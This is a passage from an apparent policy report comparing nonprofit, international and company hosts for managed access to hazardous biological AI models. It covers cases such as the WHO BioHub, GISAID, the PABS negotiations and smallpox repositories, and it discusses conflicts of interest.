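| Safe settings | No controlled computer, because the user receives the material | Isolated machines run by the host |
| Safe outputs | A promise not to disclose | Inspection of results before they leave |

IBBIS acts as an access committee, but it has not had to run a large model or monitor how people use one. After it releases a file, it relies on the user to keep their promise.

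There is also little public evidence of how well the committee works. Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many requests IBBIS has handled since October 2025, how many it refused or how long it took to decide. If only a few people have applied, the arrangement has barely been tested, but if hundreds have, the refusal rate and waiting times would be the best data available to anyone planning a similar host.

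Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS is the second author of the *Science* study, so a critic who wanted the data to challenge its findings would have to apply to an organisation that helped produce them. Her involvement probably also makes IBBIS better at judging requests. Such a host could reassure critics by keeping a study's authors off the committee that decides who may re-examine it.

### CEPI's planned platform

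The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning a Pandemic Preparedness Engine (PPX) to help the world produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes PPX as a platform of AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The agents would help with everything from tracking pathogens to designing a vaccine and preparing the application to regulators. Researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world would use the platform.

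CEPI intends to use managed access, with stricter checks for riskier data and tools. People who need full access would sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners. The same system would protect patients' records, human genomes, trade secrets and data covered by international agreements. Sharing one system should save money, but CEPI would still need different reviewers for different material.

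Access checks are one of several planned protections. CEPI wants a federated design, in which data can stay with the organisations that hold it. It also wants an AI agent that would monitor the whole system and flag possible misuse, and is working with RAND to identify ways someone could misuse the platform. None of this has been proven in use, and Carter and Olsen acknowledge that technical development is just beginning and that no ready-made solutions exist.

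CEPI's hardest problem may be deciding whom to trust. It wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance, but participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi, which CEPI held with the World Health Organization's African office, stressed that decisions about trusted users and institutions must depend on context. For example, a clear rule that every user must have recent publications might exclude a health official fighting an outbreak in a small country. CEPI could publish its criteria along with a list of other evidence it would accept, which would leave less to the reviewer's discretion.

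A two-week access review would use up 14 of the 100 days. CEPI could avoid much of that delay by approving institutions before an outbreak begins, but it would then have to keep those approvals up to date for years, because staff move and laboratories change their work.

The plan closely resembles NTI's framework, but Sarah Carter co-wrote both documents, so the resemblance is not independent support for the approach. The case studies also include an unnamed international organisation that funds vaccine research. The organisation considered governance across many countries its biggest challenge, and expected export controls to make some of its databases and models difficult to share. A nonprofit may be more acceptable abroad than a government laboratory, but it still has to obey the laws of the countries where it works.

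### Biohub's decision to publish

Biohub, the medical research nonprofit that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg founded, funds research and builds models. It has the computers and engineers that IBBIS lacks. The team from EvolutionaryScale, the company that made ESM3, joined it in November 2025. That month, Biohub (2025) also announced plans to expand by 2028 to 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. In April 2026, Biohub (2026) committed $500 million over five years to collecting data for models of the cell. Of that, $400 million will pay for its own technology and data, and $100 million will fund research elsewhere.

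An organisation in this position must decide whether to publish its own models, whether to host other people's, and what to require of the scientists it pays. Biohub has mostly chosen openness. In May, Biohub (2026) released the protein language model ESMC, the structure-prediction model ESMFold2, and an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences, all free to researchers everywhere.

Biohub's scientists used ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36–88% of the compact designs attached in laboratory tests, as did 15–29% of the designs based on antibodies. The confirmed designs bore little resemblance to sequences in public databases.

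Biohub's safety team assessed the risks of ESMFold2 before Biohub published its code and weights. Biohub also puts guardrails on the version it hosts, but these do not apply to downloaded copies. BioPharm International (2026) reports that the models are also expected to be available on other companies' platforms, including Amazon's AWS Bio Discovery.

If Biohub had followed Carter and Butchello's framework, it might have checked who received ESMFold2's weights, because the model's novel designs had worked in the laboratory. But success at designing cancer drugs does not prove that the model would be good at making a virus more dangerous, and Biohub may have been right to release it.

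The case does show that a nonprofit can have its own biases. A company may keep a harmless model closed because it wants to sell access, while a nonprofit that exists to promote open science may be too willing to release a risky one. The nonprofit's scientists may see every restriction as a failure of its mission. A host that also builds models would benefit from letting someone outside the team decide which ones to restrict.

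One unnamed organisation in the case studies, which both funds and builds models, may take a middle course. It has fully released some of its smaller models but is considering an API for others. Users might need academic credentials, and only some would get the code or training data. A funder can also attach conditions to its grants, such as requiring scientists who produce hazardous pathogen data to keep it in a secure environment. Biohub may have had little need for such a rule so far because its data programme concentrates on cells.

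### GISAID and the power to suspend users

GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, is the best-known precedent for a private nonprofit that holds pathogen data for the whole world. It was a response to distrust in the mid-2000s, when some countries were reluctant to share bird flu data because foreign scientists might publish it first and foreign companies might use it to make vaccines those countries could not afford.

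GISAID's database, which opened in 2008, offered a compromise. Contributors kept their rights in the data. Users had to identify themselves, credit the contributors and try to collaborate with them, and they could not share the data with unregistered people.

The compromise attracted far more data than any secure environment for hazardous biology has received. Chinese scientists shared early coronavirus genomes through GISAID in January 2020, and by 2023 the database held more than 15 million coronavirus sequences. Governments and vaccine makers used it to track new variants. This is good evidence that scientists in many countries will entrust valuable data to a private body if its terms protect their interests.

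Those terms also caused disputes. In early 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter urging colleagues to put coronavirus genomes in databases without such terms, because they thought the restrictions slowed research. Some scientists in poorer countries defended GISAID because its rules helped them get credit for their work.

A more serious dispute followed in March 2023, when GISAID suspended the accounts of researchers who had analysed genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said the researchers had broken its terms by publishing their analysis before the Chinese scientists who uploaded the data could publish theirs. The researchers denied this and said they had offered to collaborate. The following month, *Science* reported that other scientists had lost access to GISAID without a clear explanation, and that it was hard to establish who governed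 it.

GISAID may have had a valid complaint about the market data, since a database that lets users ignore contributors' rights will soon receive fewer contributions. But GISAID wrote the terms, judged whether someone had broken them and controlled the accounts, so researchers who disagreed had no obvious independent body to turn to, even though the data concerned the origin of a pandemic. An organization hosting hazardous models would need to be able to suspend users immediately, because waiting for a hearing could allow a leak. It could then give the suspended user a written explanation and a quick review by people who had not made the decision.

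In January 2026, Carter and Butchello cited GISAID's requirement that users register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. They compare that check with what they recommend for level 2 models, the second-lowest of their four risk levels. GISAID's success is therefore weak evidence that a nonprofit could vet users of the most dangerous models. In addition, GISAID's terms mainly protect the people who supply data, while a biosecurity host has to protect the public from people who might misuse what it hosts.

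### Can a small organisation keep a dangerous model safe?

Security is the main weakness of most nonprofit hosts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one security analyst on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. A small nonprofit might have to spend much of its budget on that post. It would also need engineers to maintain isolated computers and biologists to read applications and check results.

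Small organisations are already strained by arrangements much lighter than a secure environment. One in the case studies was preparing to share data and software from a study of DNA screening. It expected to spend staff time verifying each user and to pay legal fees for writing agreements and dealing with export controls. Standard contracts and shared tools for checking identities would help, but Carter and Butchello found neither ready for biological AI models.

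They also warn that even simple registration may be hard to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. Turnover is particularly damaging to a host that relies on personal knowledge. If the one virologist who knows most of the applicants leaves, her successor will have only her files. University groups are especially exposed because doctoral students and junior researchers usually leave after a few years. IBBIS's succession plan covers the loss of the whole organisation, not the departure of individual staff. A host could reduce its dependence on individuals by recording the reasons for each decision and having at least two people review every application.

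A nonprofit also has no legal power over users beyond what they agree to. It can reject applicants, close accounts and sue over broken agreements, but it cannot search a laboratory, compel a witness or impose a criminal penalty. A lawsuit against someone abroad could take years, and winning it would not undo a leak. Developers have the same limits, though a large company has more lawyers and can threaten to cut off other services its customers depend on.

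These weaknesses compound each other. A host that cannot punish leaks has a strong reason never to let users take copies, so it needs a secure environment, not just a signed promise. But a secure environment requires computers and security staff that small nonprofits lack. Biohub could probably afford both, but it builds models itself, so rival developers might not regard it as neutral. Few organisations are likely to combine IBBIS's distance from model development with Biohub's resources.

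A nonprofit could instead decide who may use the environment and what they may take out of it, while another organisation ran the machines. OpenSAFELY, the English system for research on patient records, works somewhat like this. A team at the University of Oxford manages the platform, but the records stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them for doctors, and researchers send their code there. IBBIS or a university consortium could similarly oversee access to a model on a cloud company's computers. The cloud company would have to protect the weights from its own staff and obey orders from the governments of the countries where it operates, so scientists who chose the nonprofit because they distrusted companies and governments would still be relying on both.

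## The case for international bodies, and what the WHO BioHub shows

An international body would answer to many governments, whereas a national laboratory answers to one and a nonprofit mainly to its own board. The United Nations' health agency, the World Health Organization (WHO), already runs the BioHub, a small system for sharing dangerous viruses, and WHO's members are negotiating a much larger one. The BioHub shows how countries behave when they put hazardous biological material under common rules, although WHO did not design it for AI models.

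### Why countries might share control

The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if a pandemic harmed everyone equally, about 96% of the harm from a leak at an American host would fall on people who had no vote on the host's rules. A government that thinks mainly of its own citizens may therefore accept too much risk. It may also undervalue research that would mostly help people elsewhere.

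A national host's foreign policy also affects whom it admits. The Senate's NAIRR bill would exclude people who work for the Chinese or Russian government. China and Russia have virologists who work on vaccines, and either country could set up a host that excluded Americans. An international committee could judge a scientist on her project and her laboratory. If it refused her, her government would find the decision harder to dismiss because it had helped write the criteria.

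There is also a practical reason to share the benefits. New diseases often appear in countries without large AI developers, and those countries hold the first samples and measurements. In 2007, the same distrust over bird flu that gave rise to GISAID led Indonesia to stop sending samples to WHO's influenza network. A host that trained models on poorer countries' data but gave access mainly to rich ones could lead the poorer countries to stop sharing too.

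### How a virus moves through the BioHub

Laboratories have usually exchanged viruses one to one. Spiez Laboratory's *Labor Spiez as Repository for the WHO BioHub Network* (2021) says this process is too slow and leaves some countries behind. WHO announced the BioHub in January 2021 as a shared alternative. Spiez, a Swiss government laboratory that specialises in nuclear, biological and chemical threats, became the first laboratory to store viruses for it, and was still the only one when WHO (2024) reported on the pilot phase.

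Deposits are voluntary. A virus goes through these steps:

1. A country signs a standard material transfer agreement, known as SMTA1, and fills in a form for the sample. The form states whether others may use it for non-commercial work, commercial work or both.
2. A courier takes the sample to Spiez, where staff grow the virus, check it for contamination and sequence its genome. The sequencing results take about two weeks.
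3. If the country consents, Spiez uploads the sequence to a public database such as GISAID.
4. A laboratory that wants the virus applies to WHO to become a "qualified entity". It signs a second agreement, SMTA2, and completes a safety checklist.
5. If WHO is satisfied, Spiez sends the laboratory a sample.

Countries and laboratories can sign the agreements in advance, so that in an emergency they only have to complete the forms for the particular virus. WHO found that this shortened the process. Delivery took an average of 35 days after a country expressed interest, and only three of those days were with the courier.

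By May 2023 the BioHub had handled 30 shipments, ten into Spiez from eight countries and 20 out to 14 countries and territories. They involved 44 samples, all of the virus that causes COVID-19. The shipments cost $101,000, and the work at Spiez cost roughly 650,000 Swiss francs a year. Of the 67 entries in WHO's October 2025 catalogue, 58 are for the COVID-19 virus, seven for mpox, and one each for Oropouche virus and the MERS coronavirus. These numbers are small compared with GISAID's, so the BioHub is more a test of procedures than of capacity.

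The best-known shipment carried the Omicron variant. South Africa told WHO on 29 November 2021 that it wanted to send a sample, the two signed an agreement on 4 December, and the courier left on 8 December, according to Health Policy Watch. The virus reached Spiez one working day later. WHO reports that the first country to receive Omicron from the BioHub used it to prepare before officially detecting its own first case. But scientists had put Omicron's genome online before South Africa offered the sample, so anyone who needed only the sequence could already get it.

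The pilot also showed how a narrow mandate can delay the response to a new outbreak. When mpox spread internationally in 2022, WHO declined requests to share the virus through the BioHub because it had told member states that the pilot would cover only the COVID-19 virus. The BioHub later accepted mpox samples, but too late for the 2022 emergency.

### Who decides, and who does the work

WHO writes the agreements and decides which laboratories qualify, while Spiez grows, stores and ships the viruses. Spiez is therefore the host, by the definition used for AI environments. Because the work was divided this way, WHO did not have to build a high-security laboratory, and Spiez did not have to decide whether a laboratory in Brazil or Ghana should receive a virus.

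WHO (2022) lists 15 criteria that a qualified laboratory must meet, including a biosecurity plan, staff training, an inventory of samples, and records of audits. NTI's framework, by contrast, includes no check of the security of the place where a scientist will keep a model's weights.

However, the BioHub relies heavily on trust. A laboratory confirms that it meets the criteria by signing SMTA2. WHO can ask for more evidence, but the criteria do not require an inspection before the first shipment. WHO also approves laboratories rather than individual scientists, much as OpenAI approves organisations and lets them choose their users.

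The rules are stricter for experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. A laboratory must report such plans to WHO before starting the work and consult an advisory group that judges whether it is acceptable. Yet the 2024 report described an advisory group for the BioHub as something WHO could set up, so this safeguard may not have operated during the pilot.

The pilot did not allow commercial use either, so a vaccine manufacturer could not use the BioHub to develop a product for sale, even though that is one of the system's main purposes. WHO had planned a third agreement, SMTA3, to cover commercial use, but did not develop it because countries had not agreed on what a company should give in return for a virus.

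### What PABS would exchange

WHO's members tried to settle that question in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Article 12 sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential, and manufacturers that join would sign binding contracts with WHO to share what they make.

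In a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. It would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to supply WHO with 10 million, at least 5 million free.

WHO already has such contracts for influenza. Under its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which followed the dispute with Indonesia, a company that receives certain flu viruses from WHO's laboratory network must promise something in return. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* gives vaccines, antiviral drugs, training and technology licences as examples. (These contracts are also called SMTA2, but they are separate from the BioHub's.)

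PABS would cover many more pathogens, and countries have not finished the annex that sets out its details. At a negotiating round in July 2026, they discussed two designs. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, explains how the designs differ.

| | Africa Group's Federated Model | European Union's Hybrid Model |
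|---|---|---|
| Control of samples and raw data | Stays with the countries that provide them | Follows common rules across existing laboratories and databases |
| Route to access | A WHO-coordinated network of national and regional institutions | Several routes with different conditions |
| Main priority | State control and early legal obligations for users | Flexibility and wide participation |

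Both designs include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and databases that WHO recognises. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier and attach it to any sequence made from that sample, so that people could trace where the data came from.

### Should users have to register?

The two sides disagree about whether anyone should be able to download a sequence anonymously. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that developing countries want users to register and accept binding contracts. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, argues that without registration nobody can tell who used a sequence, for what purpose, or whether they owe anything. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would attach obligations from the start.

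High-income countries want to keep sequence data open and prefer voluntary, flexible commitments from manufacturers, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2026). Buder reports that the EU and other industrialised countries fear that contracts covering even early research would slow that research, burden small companies, and push scientists to get their data elsewhere.

Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that controlling access gives poorer countries little leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen from another source. Governments could instead impose the benefit-sharing obligation when a company applies to sell its vaccine, since an application is much easier to observe than the use of a sequence.

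Experience with other genetic data suggests that leverage matters. The Cali Fund, which countries launched in 2025 under the UN biodiversity convention, asks for voluntary payments from companies that profit from genetic sequences. Countries expected it to raise about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588, all from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments*. Users can download the main sequence databases freely, and only 16% of their sequences include a country of origin, so it would be hard to calculate who owes what to whom.

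A secure environment for AI models would be in a better position, because if researchers could use a model only on the host's computers, the host would know who they were and could require a commitment before admitting them. Love's objection would still apply to a model with a good open substitute. Dividing the benefits among countries whose data had gone into one model would also remain difficult, because nobody has a reliable way to measure what each contribution was worth.

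Registration also appeals to people who care mainly about security. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* describes a letter in which scientists object to anonymous access to pathogen databases and warn that AI tools could make it easier to design harmful pathogens. The Biosecurity Data Levels would also require users to state why they want the sequences of many viruses, and would require their access to be logged. Advocates of benefit-sharing and advocates of security might therefore support the same registration system. But a system designed to collect benefits needs to know only who its users are and what they owe, so it could admit a dangerous user who pays.

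### Where the annex stands in December 2026

WHO's members missed their original May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex and gave themselves another year. The ninth round of negotiations ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeats the aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, in May 2027. Further rounds are due in January, February and March, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*.

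In September, negotiators were still discussing even basic terms, such as what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases could take part, according to Ramakrishnan's (2026) report for Third World Network, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains.

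It is unclear whether the final annex will mention AI. WHO's *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026), a version from March, opens by referring to sharing "materials and sequence information on pathogens with pandemic potential", which would not ordinarily include a trained model. AI models do not appear to be a main point of dispute, though negotiators could still add them. A country that wants an international host for hazardous models should not assume that PABS will provide one.

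### Smallpox: two national hosts under WHO rules

The smallpox virus has been under a stricter arrangement for decades. After WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their stocks or handed them over. Only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk, may now keep the live virus. Scientists who want to use it need approval through a WHO advisory committee, and WHO teams inspect both sites, usually every two years.

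| Job | BioHub | Smallpox repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the material | The depositing country sets permissions | The United States and Russia hold the stocks |
| Running the facility | Spiez | The CDC and VECTOR |
| Admitting users | WHO approves laboratories | A WHO committee reviews research projects |
| Setting the rules | WHO, after consulting its members | The World Health Assembly, with advice from WHO's experts |
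| Checking compliance | Laboratories declare it, and WHO can ask for records | WHO teams inspect both sites |

The arrangement has lasted through several periods of hostility between the two hosts and has allowed useful research, including tests of antiviral drugs that doctors could use if smallpox returned. A government that wanted to secure a dangerous model without giving it to an international body could follow the same approach by keeping the model at home, submitting projects for international review and admitting inspectors.

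However, an international mandate does not guarantee a trustworthy host. VECTOR was once part of the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. WHO's inspectors check the safety and security of the declared smallpox stocks but have no power to search the rest of either country for others. Even honest governments can lose track of samples. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health.

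The two hosts also have more influence than the rules suggest. The Assembly agreed in the 1990s that the remaining virus should eventually be destroyed, but it has repeatedly put off the date, partly because the United States and Russia wanted to continue research. An international body may struggle to make a powerful host give up what it holds.

Locking up the smallpox virus has become less effective. Scientists published its genome in the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported building horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. WHO restricts work with large pieces of smallpox DNA, but it cannot recall the published sequence. An AI host would face the same problem if it guarded a model whose training data and method were already public.

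### Which lessons apply to AI models

Copying and moving a virus takes time because someone has to grow it in a suitable laboratory, pack it safely, obtain permits and send it by courier. Model weights are much easier to move. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version of ESM3 would take up about 196 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under half an hour. A thief would not need to visit the building, and the host might not notice the theft because it would still have its own copy.

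This makes inspection harder, because inspectors cannot prove that nobody has copied a file. They can check vials against an inventory, although the forgotten smallpox shows that an inventory can be wrong. For files, they would have to examine logs, access controls and network connections, preferably continuously rather than every two years.

But researchers can use a model without receiving it. A laboratory in Ghana that wants to experiment on a virus needs a sample and a safe place to keep it, whereas a scientist there could query a model hosted in another country. An international host could therefore admit users from many more places than the BioHub does without giving any of them a copy. It could also end a user's access immediately, which the BioHub cannot do once a laboratory has a sample.

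The BioHub sends samples to approved laboratories, which is a poor guide for the most hazardous models because the equivalent would be giving out their weights. Its paperwork is easier to adapt. A host could offer every developer one standard deposit agreement and every university one standard user agreement, and ask them to sign before an outbreak. The deposit agreement could let a developer choose who may use the model, whether they may use it commercially and whether they may retrain it.

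Separating the roles would also work for AI. An international committee could approve users while a national computing centre ran the machines, and each could report the other's mistakes. The committee would need its own copy of the centre's logs or the right to send inspectors without notice.

The benefits for depositors would need to change the most. The BioHub promises credit to the laboratories that provide viruses, and WHO wants to add training and other support. An AI host could offer the same, along with computing time and priority access for scientists from the countries that supplied data. A company with valuable model weights might care more about protecting its trade secrets, and a share of future vaccines would mean little to it. The host might have to offer companies better security or legal certainty.

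### Would a WHO host be too slow?

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 and released GPT-Rosalind-6 in October. Between those dates, WHO's members extended their negotiations on the PABS annex by a year. A body that needed nearly 200 countries to agree on each important decision could not keep up with such models, and its rules might be out of date before they took effect.

Countries could reduce this problem by agreeing only on the general terms and leaving individual decisions to experts, as they do for smallpox projects. WHO could also start with a voluntary pilot, as it did with the BioHub, which shipped its first viruses long before countries had agreed on PABS. The mpox episode suggests the experts would need authority to cover new kinds of model without going back to every member country.

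### Could rivals run it together?

Some members of an international body would suspect others of wanting the models for weapons. Members might fill the access committee with loyal officials, block each other's scientists or use their seats to learn what the host held. If every member had a veto, the committee might approve almost nobody, but without vetoes a government might refuse to let its companies deposit their models.

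The smallpox arrangement shows that rivals can cooperate when they want the same thing. The United States and Russia both wanted to keep their stocks and to stop other countries from acquiring the virus. Their interests may overlap less on AI, because a country that disliked the rules could train its own model. The committee could make decisions by a large majority and choose scientists to serve in a personal capacity, but it could not stop their governments from pressuring them.

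### Money, the United States and computing

WHO is also weaker than when it launched the BioHub. The United States, long its largest funder, says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The remaining members had already agreed to pay higher fees, but WHO has cut its budget and staff.

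For an AI host, the loss of American cooperation might matter more than the loss of money. American companies make many of the most capable models, and the US government has already used export controls to limit who can access Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could forbid a company to deposit its weights with WHO. The withdrawal also raises doubts about the oversight of smallpox stocks, because WHO is responsible for inspecting the two official ones, and one is in the United States, which is no longer a member.

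Supporters could respond by building the host outside WHO. A smaller group of countries could set one up by treaty, as European governments did with CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and invite the United States to join. It could move faster and might agree more easily on security, but it would lose some of the legitimacy that makes an international host attractive. If the group included only rich countries, a scientist in Indonesia might see little difference between its host and a national one.

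WHO also has little experience running secure computers. It began work on a website for BioHub requests and shipments in May 2022, and its report on the pilot described the site as still in final testing. Protecting a valuable model from foreign intelligence services would be much harder. WHO could rely on a national supercomputing centre, as it relied on Spiez for a high-security laboratory, but users would then have to trust the country hosting the centre. An international body may also have legal immunity, which would make it harder to sue.

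### Has anyone proposed an international AI host?

Neither of the two main managed-access frameworks calls for a host that governments would run jointly. Others have called for international AI institutions modelled on CERN or the International Atomic Energy Agency, but mostly for general AI. A less prominent document may contain a more detailed plan for biology.

The nearest proposals concern data. In its report on the BioHub, WHO suggested exploring a secure compartment within a public sequence database. Users might have to explain why their research matters to public health or agree to provide certain benefits, and an advisory group could help decide who gets access. This would be managed access under international rules, but WHO suggested it as an option for countries that deposit viruses, not as a defence against misuse.

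The Africa Group's Federated Model goes further. Countries would keep their raw data, and users would access it through a network of institutions coordinated by WHO. Negotiators have not settled whether users could download the data. If users had to analyse it where it is stored, each institution would need something close to a trusted research environment. WHO's members would then have created, through negotiations about vaccines, many of the parts of an international host for hazardous biological AI. They would still need to add people who could recognise a dangerous result and the authority to stop users from taking that result, or a model trained on the data, out of the environment.

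## Whether a host can be independent of its own interests

A host has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose from a decision it makes on the public's behalf. A reviewer whose employer would benefit from a refusal may, in good faith, judge an application to be weaker than a neutral reviewer would. All the candidates for hosting hazardous biological AI have such conflicts, but their conflicts make different mistakes likely.

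### What each host stands to gain

Model developers earn money from the customers they admit and can lose it by admitting a competitor or a critic. They also see users' queries, which may reveal what disease a drug company is working on. Under the NTI framework, developers grade the hazard of their own models. A low grade makes a model easier to sell, and a high one lets the developer justify turning people away.

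Contracts can allow a host to act on such motives. The terms of OpenAI's Trusted Access programme let the company suspend a customer to protect its services "or its business", and OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version online. Such clauses are common in commercial software, but they are harder to accept when the customer is designing a vaccine and no other host has the model.

A government that hosts models may also build them. The US Department of Energy funds the Genesis Mission's biology and oversees the laboratories that might run an enclave, so its staff could end up judging an outside scientist who competes with their own colleagues. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict until the mid-1970s, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then split the two jobs, and the promotional half later became part of the Department of Energy.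 According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force must report on the risks of AI within 120 days while also helping to keep America ahead in it.

Research funders want their grants to produce results. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has administered many of the safety rules for the work it pays for and left much of the enforcement to committees at the grantees' own institutions. They credit this arrangement with protecting academic freedom and limiting political interference. But refusing permission for a project delays work the funder has paid for, and may suggest that the funder should not have funded it.

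Nonprofits depend on donors, some of whom may work for developers. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves. A host with similar funding might hesitate to publicly close Anthropic's account or call one of its models dangerous.

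In an academic consortium, the reviewers who best understand an application may be competing with the applicant to make the same discovery. Members of an international body may favour scientists from their own countries or try to exclude those from a rival country.

### Two requests for the same model

Suppose a company hosts a restricted model that predicts how mutations change a respiratory virus. A scientist at a rival company applies for access to design a vaccine. An academic safety tester applies to find out whether users can get round the model's safeguards, and to publish the answer. The company's interests could affect five decisions.

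| Decision | Risk for the rival | Risk for the tester | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the model | A high grade lets the company demand details of his project | A high grade lets it call her tests too dangerous | Outside experts set the grade under published rules |
| Admission | It refuses him to protect its own vaccine business | It refuses her to avoid an embarrassing result | A committee with no stake in either company decides |
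| Monitoring | Its product team learns his plans from his queries | It learns her findings early and prepares a rebuttal | Only security staff can read the logs, and an auditor checks who opened them |
| Suspension | It cuts him off shortly before he finishes | It treats her tests as misuse | Outsiders review the suspension within days |
| Release of results | It calls his best designs hazardous and keeps them | It removes the findings that make it look bad | An outside biologist reviews the results against a list of permitted reasons |

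The tester's case is harder because a good test of safeguards looks like an attack, so a company that suspended her could be acting honestly. She and the access committee could reduce the confusion by agreeing on a test plan beforehand, so that the company's security staff knew what to expect. The company should still learn about a serious flaw before the public does, since it needs time to fix the problem. A publication date set in advance would give it that time without letting it suppress the result.

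The rival may never find out why the company refused him, and an honest refusal on security grounds would look the same to him as a commercial one.

### The argument for a neutral arbiter

Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules for new pathogen data to be enforced by a neutral arbiter, one that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons. A hostile body would block useful research, while patrons would approve dangerous work too readily.

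Much of the evidence from Bloomfield and colleagues concerns the NIH, whose employees sit on the committees that control access to human genetic data. Scientists have complained of long waits, a lack of appeals, and decisions that seemed arbitrary or meant to stop research that officials disliked. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on these obstacles by Katrina Learned and colleagues, who work with cancer genomes. Applicants' complaints do not establish how often the NIH decided unfairly, but they do show why a committee should explain its decisions. An applicant who gets no reasons cannot tell whether a decision was due to caution or prejudice.

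Vague rules make the problem worse. US policy has asked scientists whether they can reasonably anticipate that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen. University ethics boards have to weigh the risks and benefits of studies far outside their members' fields. Two careful people can answer such questions differently, so a reviewer's own interests can more easily influence the result.

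The proposed Pathogen Data Board would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. It would turn the Biosecurity Data Levels into rules that a scientist could apply without much judgement. A rule might specify the virus families it covers, the properties an experiment measures, and the quantity of data that triggers each level. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself and leave the rest to institutional or regional committees with fixed deadlines. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, as people already can with some US Environmental Protection Agency decisions.

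The plan would not remove every conflict of interest. A committee at the scientist's own university has an interest in her success, so regional committees would be safer. If Congress moves slowly, the fallback is for the NIH to write a first version, which would put the largest funder of biology back in charge. Bloomfield and colleagues defend this as a stopgap and note that the NIH also pioneered protections for human research subjects. They do not say who would appoint or dismiss the board's members, and a president who could do both might steer its decisions.

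Neutral experts may also be scarce, because many people who understand both pathogen data and AI have ties to a developer, an agency or a large donor. Bloomfield and colleagues disclose such ties but state that no funder had a role in the work. Jassi Pannu, for example, has received funding and consulting fees from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose founders also created Biohub, and Tina Hernandez-Boussard has NIH grants. A board that excluded everyone with such ties might have no qualified members left, so it would do better to have members declare their interests and step aside from decisions that affect those interests.

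### Have voluntary promises held?

Until a law creates such a board, the public has to rely largely on promises that companies can withdraw. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had an argument for the change, since a careful developer that stops alone may lose the market to a careless one. But a host could use the same argument to relax its access rules whenever a competitor relaxed its own. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* similarly argues that company safeguards against biological misuse are too vulnerable to competitive pressure.

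In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators and spoke of giving them the kind of access an employee has. That promise is a better test, because outsiders can compare it with what followed.

Anthropic has given one outside organisation much of the access its own employees have. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information, such as customer data. METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified.

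Anthropic gives outside evaluators less independence in biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The evaluator best placed to judge how Anthropic handles hazardous biology is therefore among the least free to criticise it.

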